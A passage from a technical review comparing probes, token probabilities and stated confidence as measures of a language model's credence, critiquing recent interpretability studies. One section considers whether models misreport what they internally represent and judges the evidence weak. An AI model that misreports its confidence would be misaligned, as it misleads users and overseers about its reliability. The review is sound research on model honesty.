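If a probe gives a statement 0.40 and the renormalized probability of "True" is 0.92, the difference may reflect only an offset. Researchers should estimate the offset before concluding that the model's output conflicts with the probe. The usual corrections were designed to make answers more accurate and can distort a measure of credence.

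Fitting a threshold to truth labels brings back the problem with misconceptions. Villuri and colleagues got the same 81.0% by moving the threshold to the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. But the share of true statements may differ from the share the model believes. If a test set contains 100 popular myths and the model believes 80 of them, centring the margins on their median would push 30 of those beliefs below 0.5.

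Another correction uses an input with no content, such as "N/A". The researcher divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the empty input (*Beyond Performance*, 2024). With two labels, this moves the threshold to the margin for "N/A". The correction can raise accuracy substantially, as in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), where a 175-billion-parameter model went from 43.9% to 73.9% at sorting news by topic. With Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy after the correction was only 55.9%, because different empty inputs gave very different estimates of the offset.

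Negated statements offer a way to estimate the offset without labels or a probe. Suppose the margin for a statement $s$ is

$$m(s) = a \log\frac{c(s)}{1-c(s)} + b$$

where $c(s)$ is the model's credence, $a$ is a positive scale factor and $b$ is the offset. For a coherent model, the credence in "not $s$" is $1 - c(s)$, which reverses the sign of the logarithm. The margins of the statement and its negation then add up to $2b$. If "Paris is in France" has a margin of 5 and its negation has a margin of 1, the offset is 3. The raw probabilities of 0.99 and 0.73 become 0.88 and 0.12. In practice, the researcher would average the estimate over many pairs.

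This works only if the model understands the negation and has the same offset for both forms. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question in their logic task, the 0.6B model's accuracy fell to 38%, so it probably ignored the negation at least some of the time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also points out that a yes-or-no answer combines the model's verdict with two possible biases, one toward a particular word and one toward whichever option the prompt lists first. Asking both whether a statement is true and whether it is false, with the options in both orders, helps separate the three.

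Like the rescaling that Kim and Kang tested, the offset correction has to match the prompt. According to *Represented but misread*, the criterion depends on the model and prompt together. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77–83% if the offsets were similar and 63–75% if they differed by about two standard deviations. The scale can vary too. In *Represented but misread*, log-odds for texts of the same class had standard deviations of 0.61 to 2.89 in post-trained models and 0.21 to 0.53 in base models. Negation pairs don't determine the scale factor $a$, so a corrected probability may still be too extreme, though the ranking of statements is unaffected.

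If removing the offset closes most of the gap and the rank correlation is high, the original disagreement came mainly from a difference in where the two scales start. If the rank correlation remains low and neither noise nor reversed labels explain it, either the output direction lacks information that the probe reads, or the probe reads something other than credence.

Neither study can show which of those two possibilities is correct, because both score their measures against the right answer. In the Volvo example, Gemma wrote "BMW" with a probability of 0.761 and gave it a P(True) of 0.941, while the probe gave it 0.024. The model may have a low credence in BMW that its output fails to express. It may instead believe that BMW makes the bus, with the probe picking up a cue to the right answer that plays no part in that belief. The probe's $K$ would be 1 in both cases.

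## Disagreement between internal signals and stated confidence

Stated confidence is less directly tied to the activations than a token probability is, because the model has to generate it as text. If a model states 95% confidence in an answer and a probe gives that answer 0.60, the model might have a credence of 0.60 and overstate it. Alternatively, its credence might be 0.95, and the probe might have learned from correctness labels to adjust it downward. Several recent studies conclude that the model's internal credence is more accurate than its stated confidence, but most of their evidence is consistent with either explanation.

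### Where the number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests two hypotheses about when a model works out its confidence, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The model could do this only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it could assess an answer as soon as it has finished writing it, store the result, and retrieve it on request. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions to rate the answer by choosing a confidence phrase. The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its choice.

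A language model computes the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it. The activations at the line break therefore can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If altering them changes the rating, the model must have stored something there that it used afterwards. The researchers altered them in four ways, and did the same at the final colon:

| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
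|---|---|---|
| Steering: add a direction that separates high from low ratings | Rating moves, most at layers 21–25 | Rating moves, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching: blot out the answer, then restore the original activations at one position | Rating partly recovers, most at layer 25 | Rating recovers almost fully, after layer 30 |
| Noising: replace the activations with an average | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |
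| Swapping: insert activations from another question | Rating moves toward the other question's, most at layer 26 | The same, in later layers |

The same interventions on the token just after the line break had almost no effect, so the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. In the swaps, which are the most informative test, inserting the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into a question with a high one lowered the rating, although the question and answer were unchanged. Activations from another highly rated question did not lower it. The line-break activations therefore carry information about confidence itself, not only about the content of the answer.

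To trace the information's route, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. They then blocked attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens, between chosen positions. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of trials, no more than a control did. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of trials, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed it in about 20%, with the largest effect at layers 22–28. The information seems to move from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon.

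This can't be the only route, since the blocking left most of the digits unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, possibly because the information also travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. The paper therefore describes stored confidence as the dominant mechanism and allows for others. Similar experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and a reasoning model, Magistral Small, also pointed to the line break.

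The stored information is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38% at one layer. In another analysis in the paper, the line break's share was about 75%, so the figure depends on the method. The researchers infer that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

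The word "richer" needs some care, because the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answers' average log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Whatever the ratings reflect besides log-probability could be a graded belief that is often mistaken, or something unrelated to belief.

These results also affect where a researcher should apply a probe. A probe trained on the model's ratings and applied at the line break draws on the same information the model later uses to produce its rating, so the probe and the rating are likely to share errors. A probe trained on correctness at the same position may pick up quite different information.

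### Orthogonal directions and correlated readings

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. They trained two linear probes. The accuracy probe read activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution, and learned to predict the fraction of 50 attempts that the model got right. The confidence probe read activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and learned to predict that rating. On new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in its target, and the confidence probe up to 85%.

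Miao and Ungar then compared the two lists of weights, $w_a$ and $w_c$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

The cosine between the probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are orthogonal. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its likelihood of being correct separately from the confidence it expresses.

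A low cosine doesn't show that two readings are unrelated. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and four questions produce these values:

| Question | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −2 |
| D | −2 | −1 |

Suppose the accuracy probe has weights (1, 0) and the confidence probe has weights (0, 1), so that they return the first and second coordinates respectively. The cosine between the weights is 0, so a researcher who saw only the weights would miss the correlation between the readings. That correlation is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 0.8, because the two coordinates rise and fall together.

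In general, if $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the readings is

$$\text{Corr} = \frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{(w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_a)(w_c^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c)}}$$

This is guaranteed to equal the cosine only if the activations vary independently and by the same amount in every direction. Real activations are far from that. In Miao and Ungar's data, 200 directions out of thousands accounted for over 96% of the variance. Small cosines are also common in high dimensions. Two random directions in 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. A useful comparison would be the cosine between two accuracy probes trained on separate halves of the data, which might also be low.

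Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and ran further tests, which are better evidence than the cosine. They extracted ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. The highest correlation between readings from any combination of the top five accuracy directions and any combination of the top five confidence directions was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, a confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explained variance. The two signals are therefore only weakly related in this model, unlike the strongly correlated signals in the invented example.

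A weak relationship between the accuracy and confidence probes still doesn't explain why stated confidence is inaccurate. If stated confidence has a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy, a perfect accuracy probe and a perfect confidence probe will also have a correlation of 0.2, whatever the reason for the mismatch. Suppose a model honestly reports badly wrong credences. Its activations would still contain features that predict success, such as the type of problem, and an accuracy probe could learn from labels to use them. The geometry would look much the same as in a model that misreports accurate credences.

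Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship reverses when a model solves a problem and rates its confidence in a single response. For this comparison, they computed one direction by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings, and another by subtracting the average for problems the model usually fails from the average for problems it usually solves. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26, at layer 21, when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15, when the prompt asked for both a solution and a rating. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it.

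The design doesn't support that explanation well. The combined prompt tells the model to give its rating before solving the problem, so there was no written reasoning to contaminate the rating. Miao and Ungar also took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The prompts end differently, too. The rating-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", while the combined prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer, so the model is preparing for a different task at the final token.

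Differences between averages can also point the same way when probe weights do not. In the four-question example, A and B have the two highest values on both coordinates, so the average of A and B minus the average of C and D is (3, 3) for either measure. These two directions have a cosine of 1, though the weights have a cosine of 0. A change in either kind of cosine therefore needs checking against the readings.

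Other evidence suggests that solving a problem first doesn't usually make a model's confidence rating less reliable. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares ratings from before and after the model answers, with a separate prompt for each. On mathematics, the average AUROC of five open models rose from 0.59 before answering to 0.62 after, and calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.28. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

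Miao and Ungar raised Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86% by adding a steering vector to its activations, and lowered it to 18% by subtracting the vector. To build the vector, they gave the model the same problem with up to eleven different notes about confidence. One note told it to assume it was probably wrong and to stay below 20 on most problems. They then subtracted the activations for low ratings from those for high ratings on the same problem. Since the problem didn't change, the vector may mostly capture how high a number the prompt calls for.

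They then used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the stated confidence toward it. In Mistral 7B, this cut the expected calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. But the steered model was in effect reporting the probe's estimate, and they had fitted the probe and its scale to records of which answers were correct. The ordinary stated confidence used for comparison was not adjusted using those records.

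### Giving stated confidence the same labels

The same imbalance affects most reports of probes that beat stated confidence. If a model always states 95% confidence on a certain kind of question but is right 70% of the time, a probe trained on correctness can learn to return 70%, even if the model's credence in every answer is 95%.

A fair baseline recalibrates stated confidence using the same labels as the probe. A common method is isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing curve that best maps stated confidence to the observed frequency of correct answers. Here it would map "95%" to 0.70. This corrects the scale but can't distinguish between answers given the same stated confidence. If the probe still ranks answers better, the model's activations contain information about correctness that the stated numbers don't, though it remains open whether that information is a credence.

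In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions about news events, such as where a court hearing would take place. The models read news articles, reasoned in writing, and gave an answer with a probability. The researchers trained probes on activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer would turn out to be correct.

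| Model | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained for forecasting, the probe had half the calibration error of stated confidence but ranked forecasts no better. Forecasts stated at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at about 75% were right 44% of the time. Adjusting stated confidence to match these rates would probably have removed much of the gap in calibration error, but Sarfati and colleagues didn't test this kind of recalibration on forecasts. They describe the overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. The results fit equally well with the explanation that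 the model is overconfident and the probe has learned how much to correct for it.

The probe's scale also seems to depend partly on the questions used in training. On questions from Al Jazeera, its calibration error rose to 0.140, which was still lower than the 0.178 for stated confidence but more than three times the probe's error on the original test questions.

The results for GLM-4.5-Air are harder to attribute to scale. The probe ranked the model's forecasts better than its stated confidence did, and the advantage was still 0.110 AUROC among cases in which the model had not already written a probability during its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left an advantage of 0.055, with a 95% interval that included zero. So GLM-4.5-Air's activations probably contained information about correctness that was missing from its stated confidence. But the probe learned from nearly 12,000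 labelled forecasts, and some of that information may be about which kinds of question the model tends to get right.

Sarfati and colleagues included the fair baseline in an experiment on competition mathematics. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence, then recalibrated its statements. Against this baseline, the probe no longer had an advantage in calibration. Its calibration error was 0.143, compared with 0.125 for the recalibrated statements. The probe was still better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

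*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* has no such baseline. It trains probes on correctness, using activations from just before the model states its confidence. For factual questions that the model had already answered, the probes had an average calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.27 for stated confidence, and an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.66. The paper concludes that activations contain much richer information about confidence than models express.

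Part of the difference in calibration may come from how the test sets were built. The study capped correct and incorrect answers at 65% of the examples each. Suppose a model states 85% for every answer and is right 85% of the time. If researchers discard correct answers until 65% of the remainder are correct, the model's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20. A probe trained on the reduced set learns to return 0.65 and looks perfectly calibrated. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers, so the probe's advantage on that metric is more convincing.

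The study's main method trains a second predictor to use activations from before the model answers to estimate the correctness probe's output after the answer. On factual questions, the second predictor had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for a probe trained directly on the earlier activations and 0.756 for the later probe. The second predictor's training target, called "teacher confidence" in the paper, is the output of a probe trained on correctness labels, so the second predictor is indirectly trained on those labels too.

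The probe in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* was trained to detect whether researchers had inserted an error into an earlier step of an arithmetic problem. It did so with AUROCs above 0.98 in small Qwen and Llama models. When the models rated their own confidence, nearly all ratings were at the top or bottom of the scale, and answers rated at the top were wrong about as often as those rated at the bottom.

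The probe tracked whether there was a mistake above, while the stated confidence was about whether the final answer was correct. The probe was also useless for predicting whether the inserted error would spoil that answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. This doesn't support the title's suggestion that the model has an internal signal of an upcoming wrong answer that it doesn't report. The paper doesn't recalibrate the ratings, but doing so wouldn't have helped, because both ends of the scale would map to about the same number. It also doesn't show that the model contained a better estimate of correctness that the ratings didn't reflect.

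The models may also have made little use of what the probe detected. When the researchers had a model redo the faulty step, the probe flagged an error in only 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but accuracy didn't improve by a similar amount.

### Commitment to an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to stand behind its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The rating prompt didn't mention this choice.

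Kumaran compared how well the ratings predicted each outcome:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the average difference was +0.16. The effect was about as large for the four of the eight models that reason in writing before answering. For confidence computed from token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

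The difference would be positive even if the ratings were good estimates of correctness. Suppose a model rates four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and withholds anything below 0.7. The ratings then perfectly predict which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers rated 0.9 and 0.6 are right and the other two are wrong, the AUROC for correctness is only 0.75, because the wrong answer at 0.8 is rated above the right one at 0.6. The difference of 0.25 comes entirely from the threshold.

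Kumaran used the token probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. He subtracted the part of each confidence rating that they could predict and tested whether the remainder predicted abstention or correctness. If the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, it still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). In several cases the AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so a lower remainder went with more correct answers. Kumaran concludes that the ratings contain a component related to commitment but not to truth.

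This is good evidence against treating stated confidence as a straightforward estimate of correctness, but weaker evidence against treating it as a report of credence, because a credence can be wrong. A model that firmly believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon should state high confidence and stand behind its answer, even though the answer is incorrect. If a model has many such beliefs and its token probabilities don't fully capture them, the part of its stated confidence that those probabilities don't explain will predict whether it stands behind its answers but not whether they are correct, even though the ratings are honest and precise.

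To separate commitment from credence, a researcher needs cases in which one should change and the other shouldn't. For example, a higher penalty for wrong answers gives the model a reason to withhold an answer but no reason to doubt it. If stated confidence falls when the prompt includes this penalty, it at least partly reflects commitment. Kumaran varied the wording of the later choice by removing a clause that urged caution. The models withheld fewer answers, and their ratings still predicted abstention better than correctness. But the models had already given their ratings, so this change couldn't show whether the ratings themselves respond to the stakes.

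The finding also helps explain why probes trained on correctness disagree with stated confidence. Kumaran read activations just after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, the position where the earlier study of Gemma 3 had found stored confidence. A probe for the model's later decision had an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. A researcher who trained a probe on correctness would largely miss the stronger signal, and might then report a large gap between the model's internal and stated confidence.

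### Competing explanations of the gap

If stated confidence and a probe still disagree after recalibration, and the probe has passed the checks for faults of its own, there are at least four possible explanations, each with different consequences:

| Explanation | What a researcher should find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The model has a graded credence, and the number it writes loses detail | Averaging over repeated requests and formats brings stated confidence closer to the probe |
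| The number reflects commitment to the answer | Stated confidence changes with the stakes, even when the evidence stays the same |
| The number follows habits of phrasing | Changing the scale or wording changes the numbers a lot, and changing the question changes them little |
| The model misreports what it represents | The gap has a consistent direction on certain subjects or for certain audiences, and shrinks when the reason to misreport goes away |

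A model's stated confidence can lose detail when the model chooses a single number to write. Suppose that, for one answer, a model has a 55% chance of writing "90" and a 45% chance of writing "60". For another answer, the chances are 95% and 5%. If it always writes the likelier number, it states 90% both times. Weighting each number by its probability gives 76.5% and 88.5%, which recovers the difference. A researcher with access to the token probabilities can easily make this comparison. If the weighted numbers agree with the probe much better than the written ones do, much of the gap between the probe and the stated confidence comes from the choice of a single number.

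The forecasting study gives some evidence that the two measures share a source. Sarfati and colleagues removed an article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, then recorded how much the stated probability and the probe's output changed. The sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57 over 1,792 cases, and the changes were in the same direction in 84% of cases. A stated probability produced only by habit wouldn't change with the evidence in this way. But the article may affect the two measures separately, so these results don't prove that one is a report of the other.

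Habits of phrasing clearly affect stated confidence too. Ghosh and colleagues found that a model's ratings barely correlate across formats. Miao and Ungar added eleven notes to their prompts, meant to produce ratings ranging from 10–20% with the most cautious note to 95–100% with no note, on the same problems. A sentence about being careful shouldn't change a model's chance of solving an equation that much. Habit can't fully explain the ratings, though, because the swaps in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* changed the rating without changing the prompt.

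Misreporting is the most serious explanation for anyone who wants to trust what a model says, but these studies support it least. Constant overconfidence isn't enough to show misreporting, since it could also come from imitating confident writers, from training that rewards assured answers, or from credences that are too high. Eternis-Forecaster was overconfident even though its prompt stated that its reward would depend on a scoring rule under which honest probabilities do best. That removes the most obvious reason to misreport, though it doesn't rule out misreporting.

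These explanations can also be true at the same time. A model might have a credence of 0.70, be ready to commit to its answer, and choose "95%" from the few numbers it habitually writes. Training a model to state better calibrated numbers wouldn't necessarily show which of these explanations applied. Training on correctness labels can teach it to discount its old numbers, just as recalibration does, so success would not prove that it had been withholding a more accurate credence. Training on the consistency of its own sampled answers would not require correctness labels, but it would teach the model to report how much its answers vary, which may differ from how strongly it believes them.

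## Using behavior and interventions to decide between conflicting measures

When a probe gives an answer 0.60 and the model states 95% confidence in it, a researcher can also look at how the model acts on the answer. Someone who is 95% sure should be willing to act at stakes that would deter someone who is 60% sure. This test is similar to Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement. The behavior tested has to be different from the report used to build the measure, because a probe trained on stated confidence will predict stated confidence even if neither tracks the model's credence.

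Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $w$ points and passing earns nothing. A model with credence $c$ in its answer expects $c - w(1-c)$ points from giving it, so it should answer when

$$c > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Credence needed to answer | With a credence of 0.60 | With a credence of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answer | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | Pass | Answer |
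| 9 | 0.90 | Pass | Answer |
| 30 | 0.97 | Pass | Pass |

If the model starts passing when the penalty rises from 1 to 3, its choices fit the probe. If it keeps answering until the penalty is between 9 and 30, its choices fit its stated confidence. A model may be more cautious than the points justify, so the researcher should first estimate its caution from questions on which the two measures agree.

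A probe's output can predict the model's choice without showing that the signal it reads influences that choice. An obscure name in the question might lower the probe's output and separately make the model more likely to pass. To test this, a researcher can change the internal signal, keep the question the same, and see whether the choice changes. Even if it does, the intervention might have affected the choice directly, without changing any credence.

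### Predicting when a model abstains

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment that used both kinds of test. In Phase 1, GPT-4o and three other models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it with a single temperature, fitted to the answers to 1,000 other questions. A single temperature can't encode which claims are misconceptions, so using truth labels to fit it does little harm. In a separate pass, each model saw its own answer and chose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither prompt mentioned abstaining.

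Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%. The researchers modelled its choices as

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty})$$

where difficulty is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options reshuffled. They also tried other predictors, and compared them by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and rises as the fit improves:

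| Single predictor of abstention | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence from Phase 1 | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording of the question | 0.017 |
| How closely Wikipedia search results match the question | 0.005 |

This is good evidence that token-probability confidence measures more than difficulty. When GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain, a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Still, 0.106 is a modest fit. One reason may be that the two phases concern different propositions. Confidence in Phase 1 is about which of four options is right, while the warning in Phase 2 makes the decision also depend on whether any of them is right.

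In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the threshold and on its confidence from Phase 1 (standardized effects of 1.03 and 1.09). This phase also gives some information about the level of the confidence scores. If the scores were credences and the models followed the instruction exactly, a model with 80% confidence would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. The fitted switching points were all lower:

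| Model | Threshold at which it abstains half the time, given 80% confidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% |

Kumaran and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low switching point to caution, as if the model treated errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. But a fixed amount of caution would shift the switching point equally at every level of confidence, so 10 extra points of confidence would still raise it by 10. Instead, they raised it by 18 points in GPT-4o and 6.6 in Gemma. The confidence scores may therefore be on a different scale from the credences that guide the choice, and the experiment is better evidence for the order of the scores than for their exact values.

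How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. Gemma hardly ever abstained under GPT-4o's Phase 4 prompt, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2.

It also matters when researchers read the token probabilities. GPT-4o's confidence in its best answer during Phase 4 had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, compared with −0.69 for its confidence in Phase 1. But Phase 4 confidence already reflected the threshold, so the stronger correlation doesn't show that it is a better measure. Once the researchers knew Phase 4 confidence, the threshold added little to their prediction of abstention. Validating a probe against Phase 4 confidence would therefore mean comparing it with a decision about whether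 to answer.

### Why both measures can predict the same choice

Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers allowed for token-probability confidence, difficulty and the other predictors. In GPT-4o, the two signals were almost equally good at predicting abstention, but very different at predicting correctness:

| GPT-4o | Pseudo-R² for abstention, with the other predictors | AUROC for correctness |
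|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.153 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 0.148 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.215 | |

(Elsewhere the paper gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities.) A researcher who judged the signals by how well they predict correctness would discard stated confidence as nearly useless, even though it helps predict what the model does. The result also fits Kumaran's separate finding that stated confidence tracks commitment to an answer more closely than it tracks correctness.

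Kumaran and colleagues suggest that two partly separate signals influence abstention, one from producing the answer and one from evaluating it. However, two noisy measures of a single credence would also each improve the prediction. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.6 with the credence and their errors are unrelated. They then have a correlation of 0.36 with each other, which is within the range of 0.32 to 0.43 that the researchers observed. If some behaviour depended on the credence alone, one measure would explain 36% of its variance, and the two together would explain

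$$\frac{0.36 + 0.36 - 2(0.6)(0.6)(0.36)}{1 - 0.36^2} \approx 53\%$$

There is only one credence, and the second measure adds 17 percentage points because combining the two measures reduces noise. Stated confidence might also predict abstention for a reason unrelated to credence, such as the model's tendency to avoid committing to answers on certain subjects.

To look for a common source of the two confidence measures, the researchers trained linear probes on Gemma's activations in Phase 1, at the last token before the answer. At layer 37, the activations explained 58% of the variance in token-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Once the activations were included, neither measure helped predict the other, but adding the activations to either measure greatly improved predictions of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures reflect only part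 of a richer internal state.

Stated confidence was easiest to predict from activations in layers 37–40 and harder to predict from later layers. Predictions of token-probability confidence kept improving, and explained 74% of the variance at the last layer. This pattern would be expected if both measures draw on a state in the middle layers and the last layers specialise in choosing the next token. Activations from the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither measure, so the wording of the question can't fully explain the results.

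Part of the result is unsurprising because the model computes its answer probabilities from these same activations. The activations also consist of thousands of numbers, which is enough to hold two separate quantities, so the two measures could each reflect a different one. The modest correlation between the measures could come from something that affects both, such as how familiar the names in the options are. A better test of a common state would be to train a probe on one measure and see how well it predicts the other, or to alter the activations along one direction and see whether both measures change.

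The same activations only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59), so the confidence probes were not simply detecting truth. The researchers also took what the correctness probe detected beyond the two confidence measures and tested whether it predicted abstention, which it did not (AUROC 0.51). We would expect this result from a model that acts on its credences, right or wrong, but a probe that can barely detect correctness might fail to predict abstention anyway.

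The more striking result is that the activations still predicted abstention, with an AUROC of 0.77, after the researchers controlled for both measures. Also controlling for difficulty, wording and the full set of option probabilities barely lowered this. The remaining signal could be credence that both measures capture poorly. It could also be a tendency to abstain that doesn't depend on credence. A probe trained on abstention would then learn that tendency and look better than either measure.

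### Steering a model toward or away from abstaining

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B to test directly whether its confidence influences abstention. To build the steering vector, they took Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by margin, which is its confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. They averaged the activations for 25 high-margin questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-margin questions, balancing how often each option number was chosen. They then added or subtracted this vector while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

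Part of this effect comes from how the vector was constructed. The two groups of questions differed in confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27) as well as in confidence in the best option (0.64 against 0.29). The vector therefore partly separates activations that make Gemma more likely to write "5", the number of the abstain option, from activations that don't. Adding it would change how often Gemma abstains even if Gemma had no internal representation of confidence.

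The researchers took the steering vector from Phase 2 because steering vectors usually come from the context in which they will be applied, and only Phase 2 contains a decision about abstaining. They wanted the representation of confidence that guides that decision. This choice makes sense for controlling abstention, but it weakens the evidence that the vector changed confidence.

Their mediation analysis was meant to show how the steering worked. It split the effect into a path through confidence and a path through the decision rule, meaning a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. The first path accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the second for 26.2%. To measure the first, they used

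$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i} C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $C_i$ is Gemma's confidence in answer $i$, $C_{\text{abstain}}$ is its confidence in abstaining, and each $\Delta$ is the change from the unsteered run. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when $C_{\text{abstain}}$ was larger than every $C_i$. For a given question, $M_1$ therefore practically determines the outcome it is supposed to explain.

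Imagine a vector that only makes "5" more likely, tripling its odds against every other option. If we start from Gemma's average confidence in its best answer and in abstaining, the probabilities change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Other three answers together | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Abstain | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Best answer as a share of all four answers | 0.49 | 0.49 |

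The model now abstains, and $M_1$ is about −0.37, which would count as a change in confidence under the analysis. Yet the last row shows that the model's preference among the answers hasn't changed. Reporting that row for the real experiment would help show whether the vector did more than promote "5".

A cleaner experiment would build the vector from Phase 1, where the model can't abstain, by contrasting high and low confidence in the chosen answer. The researchers would then apply the vector in Phase 2. They could compare it with a vector for "5" itself, taken from questions where option 5 is an ordinary answer, and repeat the test with a different number for abstaining. They should also measure the model's stated confidence and its bets, because a vector that changes credence should change those as well as abstentions.

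Researchers who can't access a model's activations can intervene by adding a passage to the prompt that supports the model's answer, then comparing its effect with that of an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the supporting passage makes the model abstain less but doesn't change its stated penalty-free confidence, that confidence probably doesn't determine whether it abstains. On an open model, researchers could also check whether a probe's output rises enough to account for the drop in abstention.

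### Withdrawing an answer

Yang and Jia come closer to the cleaner design, because they built their steering vector without examples of the behaviour they wanted to change. They took the trivia and science questions they had used to train their probes, and subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They added or subtracted this vector only at the last token of the model's answer, then let the model continue writing.

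The models rarely withdrew wrong answers unprompted, but steering changed this dramatically. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as naming a politician born in New York City:

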